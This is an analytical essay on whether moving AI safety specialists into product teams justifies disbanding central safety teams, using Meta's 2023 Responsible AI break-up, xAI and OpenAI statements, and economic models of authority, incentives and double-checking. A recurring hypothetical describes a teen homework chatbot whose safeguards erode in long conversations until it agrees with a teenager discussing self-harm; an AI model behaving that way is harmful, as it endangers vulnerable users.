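# Embedding safety staff in product teams as a reason for disbanding central safety teams

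## What embedding means and what Meta did in 2023

Companies that build AI products usually employ some people to work out how those products could hurt someone and to get the products changed before that happens. They tend to call this work responsible AI, a loose label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and harm. Some companies put these specialists in a central team that has its own manager, budget and goals and serves the whole company. Others embed them, which means that each specialist belongs to a product, infrastructure or research group and follows that group's plan.

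AI companies that break up a central safety team often describe the change as embedding. They say they are moving the specialists into product teams so that safety becomes part of everyday development. Meta gave this reason in November 2023, and OpenAI gave a similar one in 2026. It can be a good reason, but a company that wanted to shrink its safety work without announcing a cut would probably give it too, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference from the announcement alone. Meta is a useful first example because it defended the decision on the record and had described the same team to a government only weeks before.

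### The break-up of the Responsible AI team

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and was itself called Facebook until late 2021. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* dates the Responsible AI team to 2019, though the year depends on what counts as its start. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the journalist Karen Hao (2021) traced the team to a five-person group called the Society and AI Lab. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI at the company, started that group in April 2018, just after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The group merged with a data privacy team in 2020 and took the name Responsible AI. Its main product was Fairness Flow, a tool engineers could use to check whether a model worked equally well for different groups of users, for example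 whether a speech recogniser worked for every accent.

On 18 November 2023 the technology news site The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up the team. Reuters relayed the report that day, saying most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February to build products that produce text and images. The rest would move to AI infrastructure, which works on the systems and tools for developing and running AI products, according to Verdict.

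Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would keep supporting "relevant cross-Meta efforts" in the same field. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes Meta as saying the changes would let it "better scale to meet our future needs". Meta made the embedding argument in a statement to Reuters, in which a spokesperson said the company wanted to bring the staff closer to the creation of core products, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties*.

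Meta's responsible AI team had already shrunk before Meta divided it. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted that Meta had laid off some members earlier in the year. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* summarised figures from an October Business Insider report: 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at the peak, and an estimated 25 by the autumn of 2023. These are Business Insider's estimates reported second-hand, so they are reliable only as a guide to the team's rough size and the direction of change. Business Insider also wrote that the layoffs had left "a shell of a team" with little control over its own work.

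Meta had already made this argument in September 2022, when it disbanded another group, the Responsible Innovation team of about 20 engineers, ethicists and others. In a statement quoted in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a spokesman called the work "more of a priority than ever" and said that most of the team's members were now doing it on other teams. Fortune (2022) attributed the decision to cost-cutting.

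### What Meta had told the British government

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November. The request covered nine areas, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In its reply, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" to support work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

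AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates the reply 20 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced the publication of this reply and other companies' on 27 October. The Information's story appeared on 18 November, 29 days after the first date and 22 days after the second.

The sentence was probably not false on the day Meta sent it, since the team existed and Meta was paying for it. But "continue to invest" is a generous way to describe a group that had lost perhaps a third of its people. It is unclear whether whoever drafted the reply knew what would happen to the team. In October Meta said it was investing in a team, which has members someone could count. By November the investment was in "safe and responsible AI development", an activity, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a company is doing more or less of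 it than the month before.

It also matters that Meta put the sentence under the first of the nine headings, responsible capability scaling. In its press release, the government said it wanted companies to settle in advance, under that heading, which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify if they found one, and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. Meta described its research laboratory, its Responsible AI team and the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House that July, but did not name a person to notify or a level at which work would stop. It pointed to a team instead of explaining who could do what, and three weeks later the Responsible AI team no longer existed.

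### Four things a reorganization can change

A company that reorganizes its safety specialists may change where they sit, who manages them, who decides on launches, or how much staff and funding the work gets. It can change any one of these without changing the others.

In June 2022, Meta decided that its central AI organization had made it hard to integrate the technology deeply enough into products, and it handed ownership of AI systems back to the product groups. The Responsible AI team was an exception. Meta (2022) announced that it would join the Social Impact team, and it moved there as a unit, so its members had new managers but the same colleagues. Layoffs in 2023 shrank the team, but the remaining members stayed together until November, when Meta reassigned them within the company.

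These four things matter because, to prevent a harm, a company needs someone to see the problem while there is still time to fix it, and then has to act on what that person saw. The first condition is access, which means learning of a product's plans and problems early enough to change them. The second is authority, and its strongest form is launch authority, the recognised power to delay, change or block a release. Where people sit mainly affects access. The reporting line, meaning the chain of managers who set a person's goals, pay and promotion, affects whether someone who has seen a problem will keep raising it. Money and headcount limit how many products anyone looks at.

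### One launch under three arrangements

A hypothetical company plans to release a homework chatbot for teenagers on 1 March. A new memory feature lets one conversation run for weeks, but the chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on. A teenager who mentions self-harm on the first day gets a helpline number, while after twenty days of chat the chatbot agrees with whatever the teenager writes. In November, while the engineers are still designing the memory feature, fixing this would take two days. By February they have built the rest of the product around the feature, and the fix would delay the launch to the end of March. The company has a safety specialist named Ruth.

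Suppose first that Ruth belongs to a central team of ten people who serve forty product groups. She hears about the chatbot on 8 February, when the product group requests a review, and she takes a week to find the flaw. Her manager, the head of safety, then asks the vice president who owns the chatbot for a delay. Ruth's manager has no stake in the launch date, and nobody lowers Ruth's performance rating for being a nuisance. But she has found the problem about three months late, when the repair costs most and the vice president least wants to hear about it.

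If Ruth is instead embedded with the chatbot's engineers, she is in the meeting in November where somebody sketches the memory feature on a whiteboard. She asks what happens in very long conversations. They test this on a prototype and find a problem, which an engineer fixes in two days without anyone having to block anything. If most safety problems were like this one, the argument for embedding would be close to decisive.

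Some problems only show up late, though. Suppose the flaw first appears in the final version of the model, which arrives on 8 February. Ruth still learns of it sooner than a central team would. Her manager is now the chatbot's product manager, who has promised a launch on 1 March and also writes her performance review. She tells him, and after thinking it over he decides that few teenagers will chat for twenty days running. He may be right, but no one else in the company has the job of hearing her concern.

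The third arrangement, hub and spoke, is meant to combine the benefits of both. Embedded specialists are the spokes, and a small central team, the hub, supports and oversees them. Ruth keeps her desk among the engineers, so she still catches the November version of the flaw. A hub of four people sets the tests she runs, has a say in her review, and expects a copy of any serious finding. In February the head of the hub therefore hears about the flaw on the same day as the product manager, and can take it to the vice president. Something like this was once Facebook's stated practice. Mike Schroepfer, then its chief technology officer, told Hao that the company sets up a dedicated team when an area is important and poorly defined. Product teams take on more of the work as the area matures, he said, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with new research. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst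 interviewed by TechTarget about the 2023 break-up, saw some logic in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, but said a company still needs a separate layer to oversee risk, legal matters and compliance.

In all three versions of the February story, the matter ends up with a manager on the product side. The company's launch rule determines what that manager may do, whether Ruth sits upstairs or beside the engineers. If the rule requires the head of safety to sign, the launch waits until the end of March. If the rule lets the vice president decide after taking advice, the chatbot may well go out on 1 March with a promise to repair it later. A company could even give Ruth full formal authority over launches while she is embedded, but she would have to use it against the man who writes her performance review. This is why people who study these arrangements care about an independent check,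 meaning a review by people who do not report to those who gain from the launch.

Even a head of safety who can block any release will miss flaws that take more than a week to find if they see each product for only a week.

### What Meta's announcement settled

A company that says it moved safety staff into product teams has explained only where they now work. Meta was clear enough about this, saying that most went to generative AI and the others to infrastructure. The public record on the other three matters is thinner and has to be pieced together.

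The specialists probably got managers in the generative AI group, as people who join a product group normally do. But Meta's statements did not describe the new reporting lines or specify whether anyone outside the group would still have a say in their goals or pay. That would have mattered at Meta in particular. Hao wrote in 2021 that pay incentives at Facebook still depended on engagement and growth. She reported that performance reviews and salaries depended on finishing projects, so employees learned to drop those that met resistance from above. A former researcher told her that leaders hesitated a lot over anything that reduced engagement. Her account concerns Facebook's news feed and content ranking some years earlier, and the generative AI group may have worked differently, but it shows the pressures an embedded specialist could face when reporting to a manager in a product group.

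The break-up may not have taken away any launch authority. In 2018 the founders of the Society and AI Lab hoped that it would eventually become the company's hub for evaluating AI projects, with the power to stop those that broke its guidelines. By 2021 that had not happened. According to Hao, fairness testing was still largely optional, and none of the teams that worked directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to do it. That summer the company offered product teams fairness consultations and said the Responsible AI team had begun to develop an impact assessment that "we hope will complement our existing launch review processes" (Facebook, 2021). There is no sign in either account that the team could stop a release.

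Other people at the company could block a launch. A former researcher told Hao about a model for detecting medical misinformation that had noticeably cut the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Members of the policy team, under the vice president Joel Kaplan, judged that the model affected conservative users more than liberal ones, and told the researchers they could not deploy it until that difference was gone. This is one person's account. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied this pattern and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. If the account is right, a policy group at Facebook used its power over launches to block a safety measure, based on a definition of fairness that contradicted the Responsible AI team's own written guidance.

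Anyone who says that Meta removed a check on its products in November 2023 would have to show that the team could hold products back. If the team had no authority over launches, embedding its members could not have preserved any. They would still rely on persuasion, but would now have to persuade their own managers. In its reply to the British government, Meta names one process that every new product goes through, the privacy review, and it put the training data for its language model Llama 2 through that review. The reply does not identify who could hold back an AI model for reasons other than privacy.

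Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a document on catastrophic risks, has its Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether a model needs further testing, needs more safeguards or can be released. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who must approve deployment, so risk assessment and the launch decision are in the same reporting line. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A flaw like the one in Ruth's chatbot would fall outside it and go to a separate risk review that Meta describes as mandatory for all new launches. None of this shows who had the power to make these decisions in November 2023.

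The best public figure for the team's size just before the break-up is Business Insider's estimate of 25 people. Meta did not say how many of them would continue doing safety work or how much of their week they would spend on it, and it gave no budget. If all 25 did only safety work in their new groups, Meta kept 25 full-time equivalents (one is the work a person does in a full-time job) and lost no safety labour. If each spent one day in five on safety and the rest on ordinary product work, Meta kept five. Both outcomes are consistent with everything the company said that week, including Carvill's promise that the staff would support "relevant cross-Meta efforts".

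## The case for moving specialists into product teams

Meta told Reuters that it wanted its responsible AI staff closer to the creation of core products. OpenAI gave a slightly more ambitious reason for a reorganization in July 2026. It said that safety work should feed more directly into its choices about models, products and releases, according to *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026). The full argument is better than these brief statements suggest.

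### Why it helps to be in the room

By the time a product group asks for a safety review, it has usually made most of the important choices. It has picked the data, designed the interface and told the sales staff what is coming. A reviewer who arrives then can only accept the product, patch it or ask for a delay. Ruth got her two-day fix in November, before anyone had made any promises. Responsible-AI staff at large companies have told interviewers that product groups often consult central teams late, so the February review in her story is plausible.

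Embedded specialists also know the system. A central reviewer learns about a product mostly from a form the product group fills in, which covers only the questions asked. After a year of working with the engineers, an embedded specialist might know that they switched off a filter in the spring because it slowed the replies, or that hardly any of their test conversations come from children under fifteen. The specialist can also propose a change to the code where a central reviewer might only register a concern. Engineers tend to discount advice, sometimes rightly, from people who don't know how the system works.

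Another claimed benefit is that the rest of the team learns from the safety specialist. An engineer who has watched them test a twenty-day conversation may test a long one unprompted next time. Software companies rely on the same effect when they appoint security champions, who are ordinary engineers with some responsibility for security in their own team. This is the hardest of the claimed benefits for an outsider to check. It also depends on the specialist having time to teach, which they may not have if their manager fills their week with product work.

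A central team can have too much work to review every change carefully. Ruth's team had ten people serving forty product groups. If each group made one substantial change a month, the team would have 480 changes to review a year. Ten people working 45 weeks each have 450 weeks between them, which is less than a week per change, and Ruth needed a full week to find one flaw. The team would have to skip some changes and skim others. Hiring more reviewers would not cover the small choices that engineers make every day without submitting them for review.

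Finally, a separate safety team gives everyone else an excuse to neglect safety. An engineer who knows that a review is coming can build first and leave the safety problems to the reviewers. Chloé Bakalar, who led AI ethics at OpenAI until July 2026, warned a conference audience about this habit. "You shouldn't just come to people like me," she said, as quoted in the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, reports that she was Meta's chief ethicist from November 2021 to August 2025, so she held that post when Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Some people probably do use a separate team as an excuse, but a coming review can also make people more careful, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

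### Formal and real authority

A sceptic will accept all this but object that Ruth, sitting among the engineers, can no longer say no. The best answer comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have the right to reject any plan its managers propose, but if the directors know little about the business, they will approve nearly everything, and the managers will have the real authority because they have the information.

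In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look identical at the start. Each project brings the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. Both of them investigate. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and then she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has succeeded, which happens with probability e, he recommends his favourite and she agrees to it. She does so because a blind choice of her own could be disastrous, while his favourite is worth something to her on average. Call that average a fraction α of her best possible profit, B. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

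E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose that E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.6. The superior then decides from her own knowledge 20% of the time. The subordinate's recommendation goes through 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and in the remaining 16% neither knows anything and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore settles the matter about three times as often as the superior, even though he has no right to decide.

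If the vice president who owns the chatbot is Ruth's superior, Ruth doesn't need a veto to influence decisions. The vice president can't judge a claim about very long conversations, so she may well go along with someone who can. The specialist who knows the product best is the most likely to be able to judge such claims, which is an argument for placing specialists among the engineers.

The model is less favorable to a central team that has a veto. In that case the head of safety is the superior, and the product group is the subordinate with the information. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior loses real authority when she has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time to investigate. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they first see it when it is finished. A safety team that first hears of a product three weeks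 before launch is in much the same position. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior investigates less when the product will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking shortens the time in which it can earn money. An AI model that its maker expects to replace within months is an extreme case.

A company may choose not to solve this by staffing the review properly. In the model, the most profitable firm always gives the superior more subordinates than she can comfortably watch. Her inattention leaves them room to pursue their own ideas, so they work harder. If real companies behave at all like this, a thin central review team is a predictable result of wanting energetic product groups rather than a temporary oversight.

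In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate withholds information when the superior's preferred project would benefit him less than he can expect from pursuing his own. With the numbers above, he would help her investigate only if her preferred project gave him more than 80% of the benefit of his own. Product engineers who fear a delay will volunteer little to the person who can impose one. They may talk more freely to a colleague on their team who has no veto.

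Aghion and Tirole acknowledge the main limit of their theory, which is that the superior defers only if she knows much less than the subordinate and their aims are not too far apart. A vice president one week before launch may know nothing about long conversations, but she knows what a delay will cost. Unlike the uninformed superior in the model, she also has a favourite option that she can choose without advice, which is to launch on time. Ruth's knowledge should therefore give her considerable real authority over design questions on which her manager has no strong view, but much less over the launch date. The result about holding back information can also work against embedding, because once the chatbot's product manager sets Ruth's pay, Ruth becomes the subordinate who has to consider what information to share.

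### Problems seen and problems fixed

Embedding seems to improve access a great deal and may cost some authority, so whether it is a good trade depends on how much of each. The following example is purely illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A company fixes a problem only if someone sees it in time and a manager then acts on it, so

share of problems fixed = share seen in time × share of those acted on.

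Suppose a central team sees 30% of the problems and gets managers to act on 80% of those, so the company fixes 24% of all problems. Embedded specialists see 90%, but they have to argue with their own managers and get action on only 25% of what they see, so the company fixes 22.5%. The embedded specialists nearly match the central team despite losing three out of four arguments, and they overtake it if they win more than about 27% (24 ÷ 90).

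Even if the central team in this example had an absolute veto and won every argument, the company would fix only 30% of the problems, because the team would not see the rest. Embedded specialists could match that by winning one argument in three. Extra authority adds very little when a team sees few of the problems, and this is probably the strongest point in favour of embedding.

The most important thing the example leaves out is severity. Suppose there are 100 problems, of which 90 are minor and 10 are severe enough that fixing them would delay the launch. Embedded specialists see 90% of both kinds, but win 40% of the arguments about minor problems and only 10% of those about severe ones. The company then fixes about 33 problems, only one of them severe. If the central team still sees 30% of all problems and wins 80% of its arguments, the company fixes 24, of which two or three are severe.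 Which arrangement is safer depends on how much worse the severe problems are. A manager might listen more carefully when a problem is severe, but severe problems are often expensive to fix, and a manager with a launch date has the most reason to resist those.

The figure of 90% also assumes a specialist in every product group. A company that moves ten specialists into forty groups leaves thirty without one. If problems are spread evenly, the specialists will see 90% of a quarter of them, or 22.5%, which is fewer than the central team saw. A sensible company would send its specialists to the riskiest products. If those ten groups had 80% of the problems, the specialists would see 72% of the total. If the problems are less concentrated, the company needs more specialists, or ordinary engineers who have learned to spot problems without one. So the workload argument alone does not favour embedding,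 because the company still has only ten specialists after the move.

The two shares also depend on each other, which helps the case for embedding. A manager who refuses to delay a launch by a month may approve a two-day fix early in development. Specialists who hear of problems early should therefore win more arguments, because they are asking for less, and the 25% estimate of how many they win may be too low. Over the longer run, though, specialists who lose three arguments out of four may stop raising objections, which would have the opposite effect.

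### "Everyone's job is safety"

If engineers can learn to treat safety as their own task, a company might question whether it needs safety specialists at all. Elon Musk made roughly this argument about xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in February 2026.

xAI was in some turmoil at the time. Half of its founding team had left by 11 February, as Nolan reported in *X-odus* (2026). That day Musk presented a new structure to the staff with four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software business that AI agents would run. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Two days later Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, reported that the organization chart Musk had shared did not mention a safety team. A former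 employee told Field that the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. Another said that engineers would immediately "push to prod", meaning that they sent changes straight to the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Both men had left the company and spoke anonymously.

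Musk replied on his social network, X, "Because everyone's job is safety," and contrasted this with "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX, his car and rocket companies, have no safety team and make the safest car and the safest rocket. The fullest version of his words is in a personal blog post by Moth, *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*. This is a weak source for a quotation, but *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted on 15 February, has the same key phrases. In that article's paraphrase, however, Musk said only that the two companies lack a massive, independent safety department. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not address the claims about engineers pushing everything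 straight to production.

The criticism of central safety teams is partly fair. A team that cannot change anything may do little except reassure the public, and in 2023 Meta's Responsible AI team had no visible power to stop a release. But a company can give a powerless team some power instead of disbanding it. If it disbands the team, the same managers face the same launch dates with fewer people to tell them about problems.

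The comparison with cars and rockets is weak even if Musk is right about how his companies are organized. SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration for its commercial launches, and NASA reviewed its crew capsule before astronauts flew in it. American car makers must meet federal safety standards, and a regulator can force a recall. So people outside both companies do some of the checking that an internal team might do. No American agency had to approve a new version of Grok in February 2026. Engineers also find out quickly when a rocket fails, whereas a chatbot can agree with a distressed teenager for weeks without anyone at the company noticing.

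OpenAI made a milder statement that August, after the Financial Times had reported Bakalar's departure. The newspaper quoted a person familiar with her role, who said that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement. Ramesh, relaying the report, says OpenAI had no plans to replace her directly. A spokesperson responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that a number of research teams drive the ethical side of building models. The statement covered only ethics, not all of safety, and attributed the work to several unnamed teams rather than to everyone.

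Bakalar had used similar words at the conference, where she called ethics "everyone's responsibility" and said that no one person should serve as "the moral centre of an AI developer". But her own job was to lead that work. She was criticizing companies that leave ethics to one specialist, and a company can address this by keeping the specialist and getting everyone else to help. Nothing in her quoted remarks supports having no specialist.

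Each part of the case for embedding depends on specialists, so it does not support leaving safety to engineers alone. Hearing about a plan early helps only if someone in the meeting recognises the danger in it. Engineers pick up the habit of testing long conversations by watching someone who already has it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority goes to whoever has the information, but there may be no information if finding out about harm is nobody's particular job. If engineers attend every meeting but recognise only 10% of the problems, the company will fix at most 10%, even if it acts on every one they recognise.

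Another old objection is that a task shared by everyone may be done by no one. Aghion and Tirole describe a version of this problem among owners who split the profit from a project. Each owner can investigate the project, but has only part of the stake and benefits if any of the others learns something, so each hopes that somebody else will do the work. Suppose a single owner would investigate hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding out what the project is worth. If ten equal owners share the same stake, and the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, each settles for a chance of under 4%, and the chance that at least one of them finds out is about 31%. Engineers who share responsibility for safety face a similar temptation, though they are not quite like partners who share a profit.

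In the same discussion, the result reverses and sharing works if each person can do a little with almost no effort but would need a great deal of effort to do more. Ten people who each have a 10% chance of spotting a problem without extra effort have a 65% chance between them, compared with 10% for one person. So "everyone's job" is a reasonable rule for quick checks, such as running a standard set of risky prompts before changing a model. It is a bad rule for flaws like Ruth's, which take a week of one person's full attention, and somebody still has to write the standard prompts.

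A company could defend the rule by making each engineer answer for a particular component, with consequences for pay, so that nobody could leave the work to others. Musk's reply mentioned nothing like that. One of Field's sources said of working at xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The other said that xAI made many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

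## The case for a separate team with its own reporting line

The case for a separate team starts with the embedded safety specialist's manager, who usually gains from the launch. Ruth's product manager writes her performance review, and she would like a promotion, so he can influence her without threatening her. When she writes up what she found about twenty-day conversations, she can defensibly call it either a reason to delay or a known limitation to revisit after release. She will probably choose the second slightly more often than she would if someone else wrote her review, and nobody, perhaps not even Ruth, could say afterwards which choices were affected.

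### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

The best evidence for this worry comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain heavily polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The auditor's report goes to the regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants to new terms and left the rest on the old ones. Late in the second year, a technical agency made unannounced visits to a sample of the plants on the old terms and repeated the auditors' measurements at the same places. About 29% of the audits had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many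 of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors presumably took none.

Each plant on the new terms had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, the technical agency re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended on accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they were actually emitting.

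Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each one's reports from the two kinds of plant and found that the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that a specialist's honesty can depend on the terms of her work, such as who pays her.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effect of central pay from that of the repeat measurements. Ruth also has more protection than a contractor who needs the plant's business next year. But her position is worse in that she doesn't run an auditor's risk of being caught shading a result. A second measurement can expose a false pollution reading, while nobody can prove that "known limitation" should have read "reason to delay".

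### How a reward for launching draws effort from safety

Ruth might also never find the flaw because her manager has filled her week with other work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, described this problem in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). According to internal documents that NPR obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Separate assessors previously had to approve product updates before release. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision from an AI system, and decide for itself whether to ask for a human review. Krieger said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that "it's not what they are incentivized to prioritize". He also said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that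 miss significant risks".

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Krieger is not neutral, since Meta disbanded the Responsible Innovation team the year he left. But economists had worked out the mechanism he describes long before.

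Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when some are much easier to measure than others. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or writing, which the tests miss. The paper also mentions a South Carolina geography teacher who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A launch date is as easy to measure as a test score, but harm prevented because somebody spent a week looking for it is about as hard to measure as curiosity.

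A small version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. An embedded specialist divides her effort between helping the launch (e1) and looking for harm (e2). Each unit of launch effort brings her a reward w1, and each unit of safety effort a reward w2. These need not be bonuses, and w2 can include her conscience and professional pride. She chooses the efforts that maximise

w1 × e1 + w2 × e2 − ½ × (e1² + e2² + 2k × e1 × e2).

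The part after the minus sign is what the work costs her in time and fatigue. The squares mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the one before. The number k measures how far the two tasks compete for the same energy. At k = 0 they don't compete at all. Here k is 0.5, so the more she does for the launch, the harder safety work becomes. At her best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs, which means that

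e1 + 0.5 × e2 = w1 and e2 + 0.5 × e1 = w2.

Solving for safety effort gives e2 = (w2 − 0.5 × w1) ÷ 0.75. (If the launch reward is so low that e1 would come out negative, she does no launch work and e2 simply equals w2.) With w2 fixed at 0.4, her choices are these:

| Reward for launch work (w1) | Launch effort (e1) | Safety effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
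| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

The reward for safety is the same in every row, and her conscience is as strong in the bottom row as in the top. By the bottom row she has stopped looking for harm because the launch pays twice as much. Her total effort has doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, so she looks more productive to her manager.

An employer can get more effort on a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure safety work, the employer can only do the second. In one version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus for the measurable task. An AI company that adopted such a contract would have to stop rewarding its product groups for launching on time, which seems unlikely.

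The company could instead give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should belong to one worker, with one worker taking the tasks that are hardest to measure and another taking those that are easiest to measure. The employer can then pay the second worker strongly for results without drawing anyone away from the first worker's tasks. With the numbers above, an engineer who does only launch work for a reward of 0.8 supplies 0.8 of it, and a specialist who does only safety work for a reward of 0.4 supplies 0.4. The company gets less launch work this way, because two people who each did both jobs at those rewards would have supplied 1.6 of launch work between them, though no safety work.

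The model concerns how specialists are rewarded, not where they sit. A specialist who sat among the engineers, but whose pay and promotion did not depend on the launch, would also supply 0.4. The model therefore supports a separate reporting line, but not necessarily a separate floor. It also counts against letting the product manager write the specialist's performance review, because he will tend to reward whoever helped him ship, whatever safety criteria the review form lists.

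Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work, since quality can't always be separated from output. In November, for example, Ruth's fix came from an engineer building the memory feature differently to make it safer, and no company could have given that safety work to another team. The two tasks may also help each other. The main claim for embedding is that building the product makes its dangers easier to see. If k is −0.2 for this reason, a launch reward of 0.6 raises safety effort from about 0.42 to about 0.54. k is plausibly negative in November, when the specialist learns the system by helping to build it, and positive in late February, when everyone is short of sleep.

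### Why a second check has to be independent

Even people with perfect incentives make mistakes, and a company can guard against them by checking each launch twice. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how the arrangement of decision-makers affects an organization's errors. Everyone in their analysis sometimes accepts a bad project and sometimes rejects a good one. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each evaluator in turn approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

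If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad launches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of bad launches (0.2 × 0.2) get out in a hierarchy, where both reviewers must approve. If the product group can go to the second reviewer after the first has refused, the arrangement is a polyarchy, and 36% get out.

The 4% figure assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If the second always defers to the first, the pair miss the same 20% that one person would. If she defers half the time, they miss 12%. An embedded specialist whose manager has already decided that the product is ready is at some risk of deferring in the same way.

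Even when a second check is required, it can rarely be independent. Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. In Westbrook and colleagues (2020), *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on the wards of one such hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses skipped it or left it incomplete for 6.5% of these. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Where the rules required a double-check, doing one made no significant difference to the number of errors or their potential severity. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

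With only 36 independent checks, the researchers could not tell whether independence would have helped. They found fewer errors when nurses double-checked without being required to, but these nurses may be more careful anyway or know which doses to worry about. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before seeing anything the first nurse did.

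This advice is a problem for central safety teams too. A team that reviews a launch using the form and test results sent by the product group is like the second nurse, even if its members' pay has nothing to do with the launch. To be independent in this sense, the team needs its own access to the model and enough time to run its own tests, and ten people who serve forty product groups don't have much time.

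Extra checks also stop good launches. If each reviewer wrongly stops 10% of them, two independent reviewers together stop 19%, because a good launch has to get past both (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Out of 100 launches of which 10 are bad, one reviewer lets through 2 bad ones and wrongly stops 9 good ones. Two reviewers let through 0.4 bad ones on average and stop about 17 good ones. The second reviewer prevents 1.6 bad launches and stops 8.1 more good ones, so, leaving aside her salary, she is worth having if a bad launch does more than about five times the damage of a stopped good one. That may not be true of a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it surely is of a chatbot that teenagers talk to about self-harm, particularly if stopping a launch only delays it by four weeks. Sah and Stiglitz returned to this balance in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), where they worked out the best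 number of evaluators and how it changes with circumstances.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a standard risk-management model to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and release a product. The second line monitors how they manage its risks and challenges them. The third line, usually the internal auditors, assesses the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. A company that moves its central safety team into product groups turns second-line staff into first-line staff. It may then have more people looking at each product, but unless it builds another second line, nobody will have the daily job of challenging what they report.

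### What scattered specialists lose

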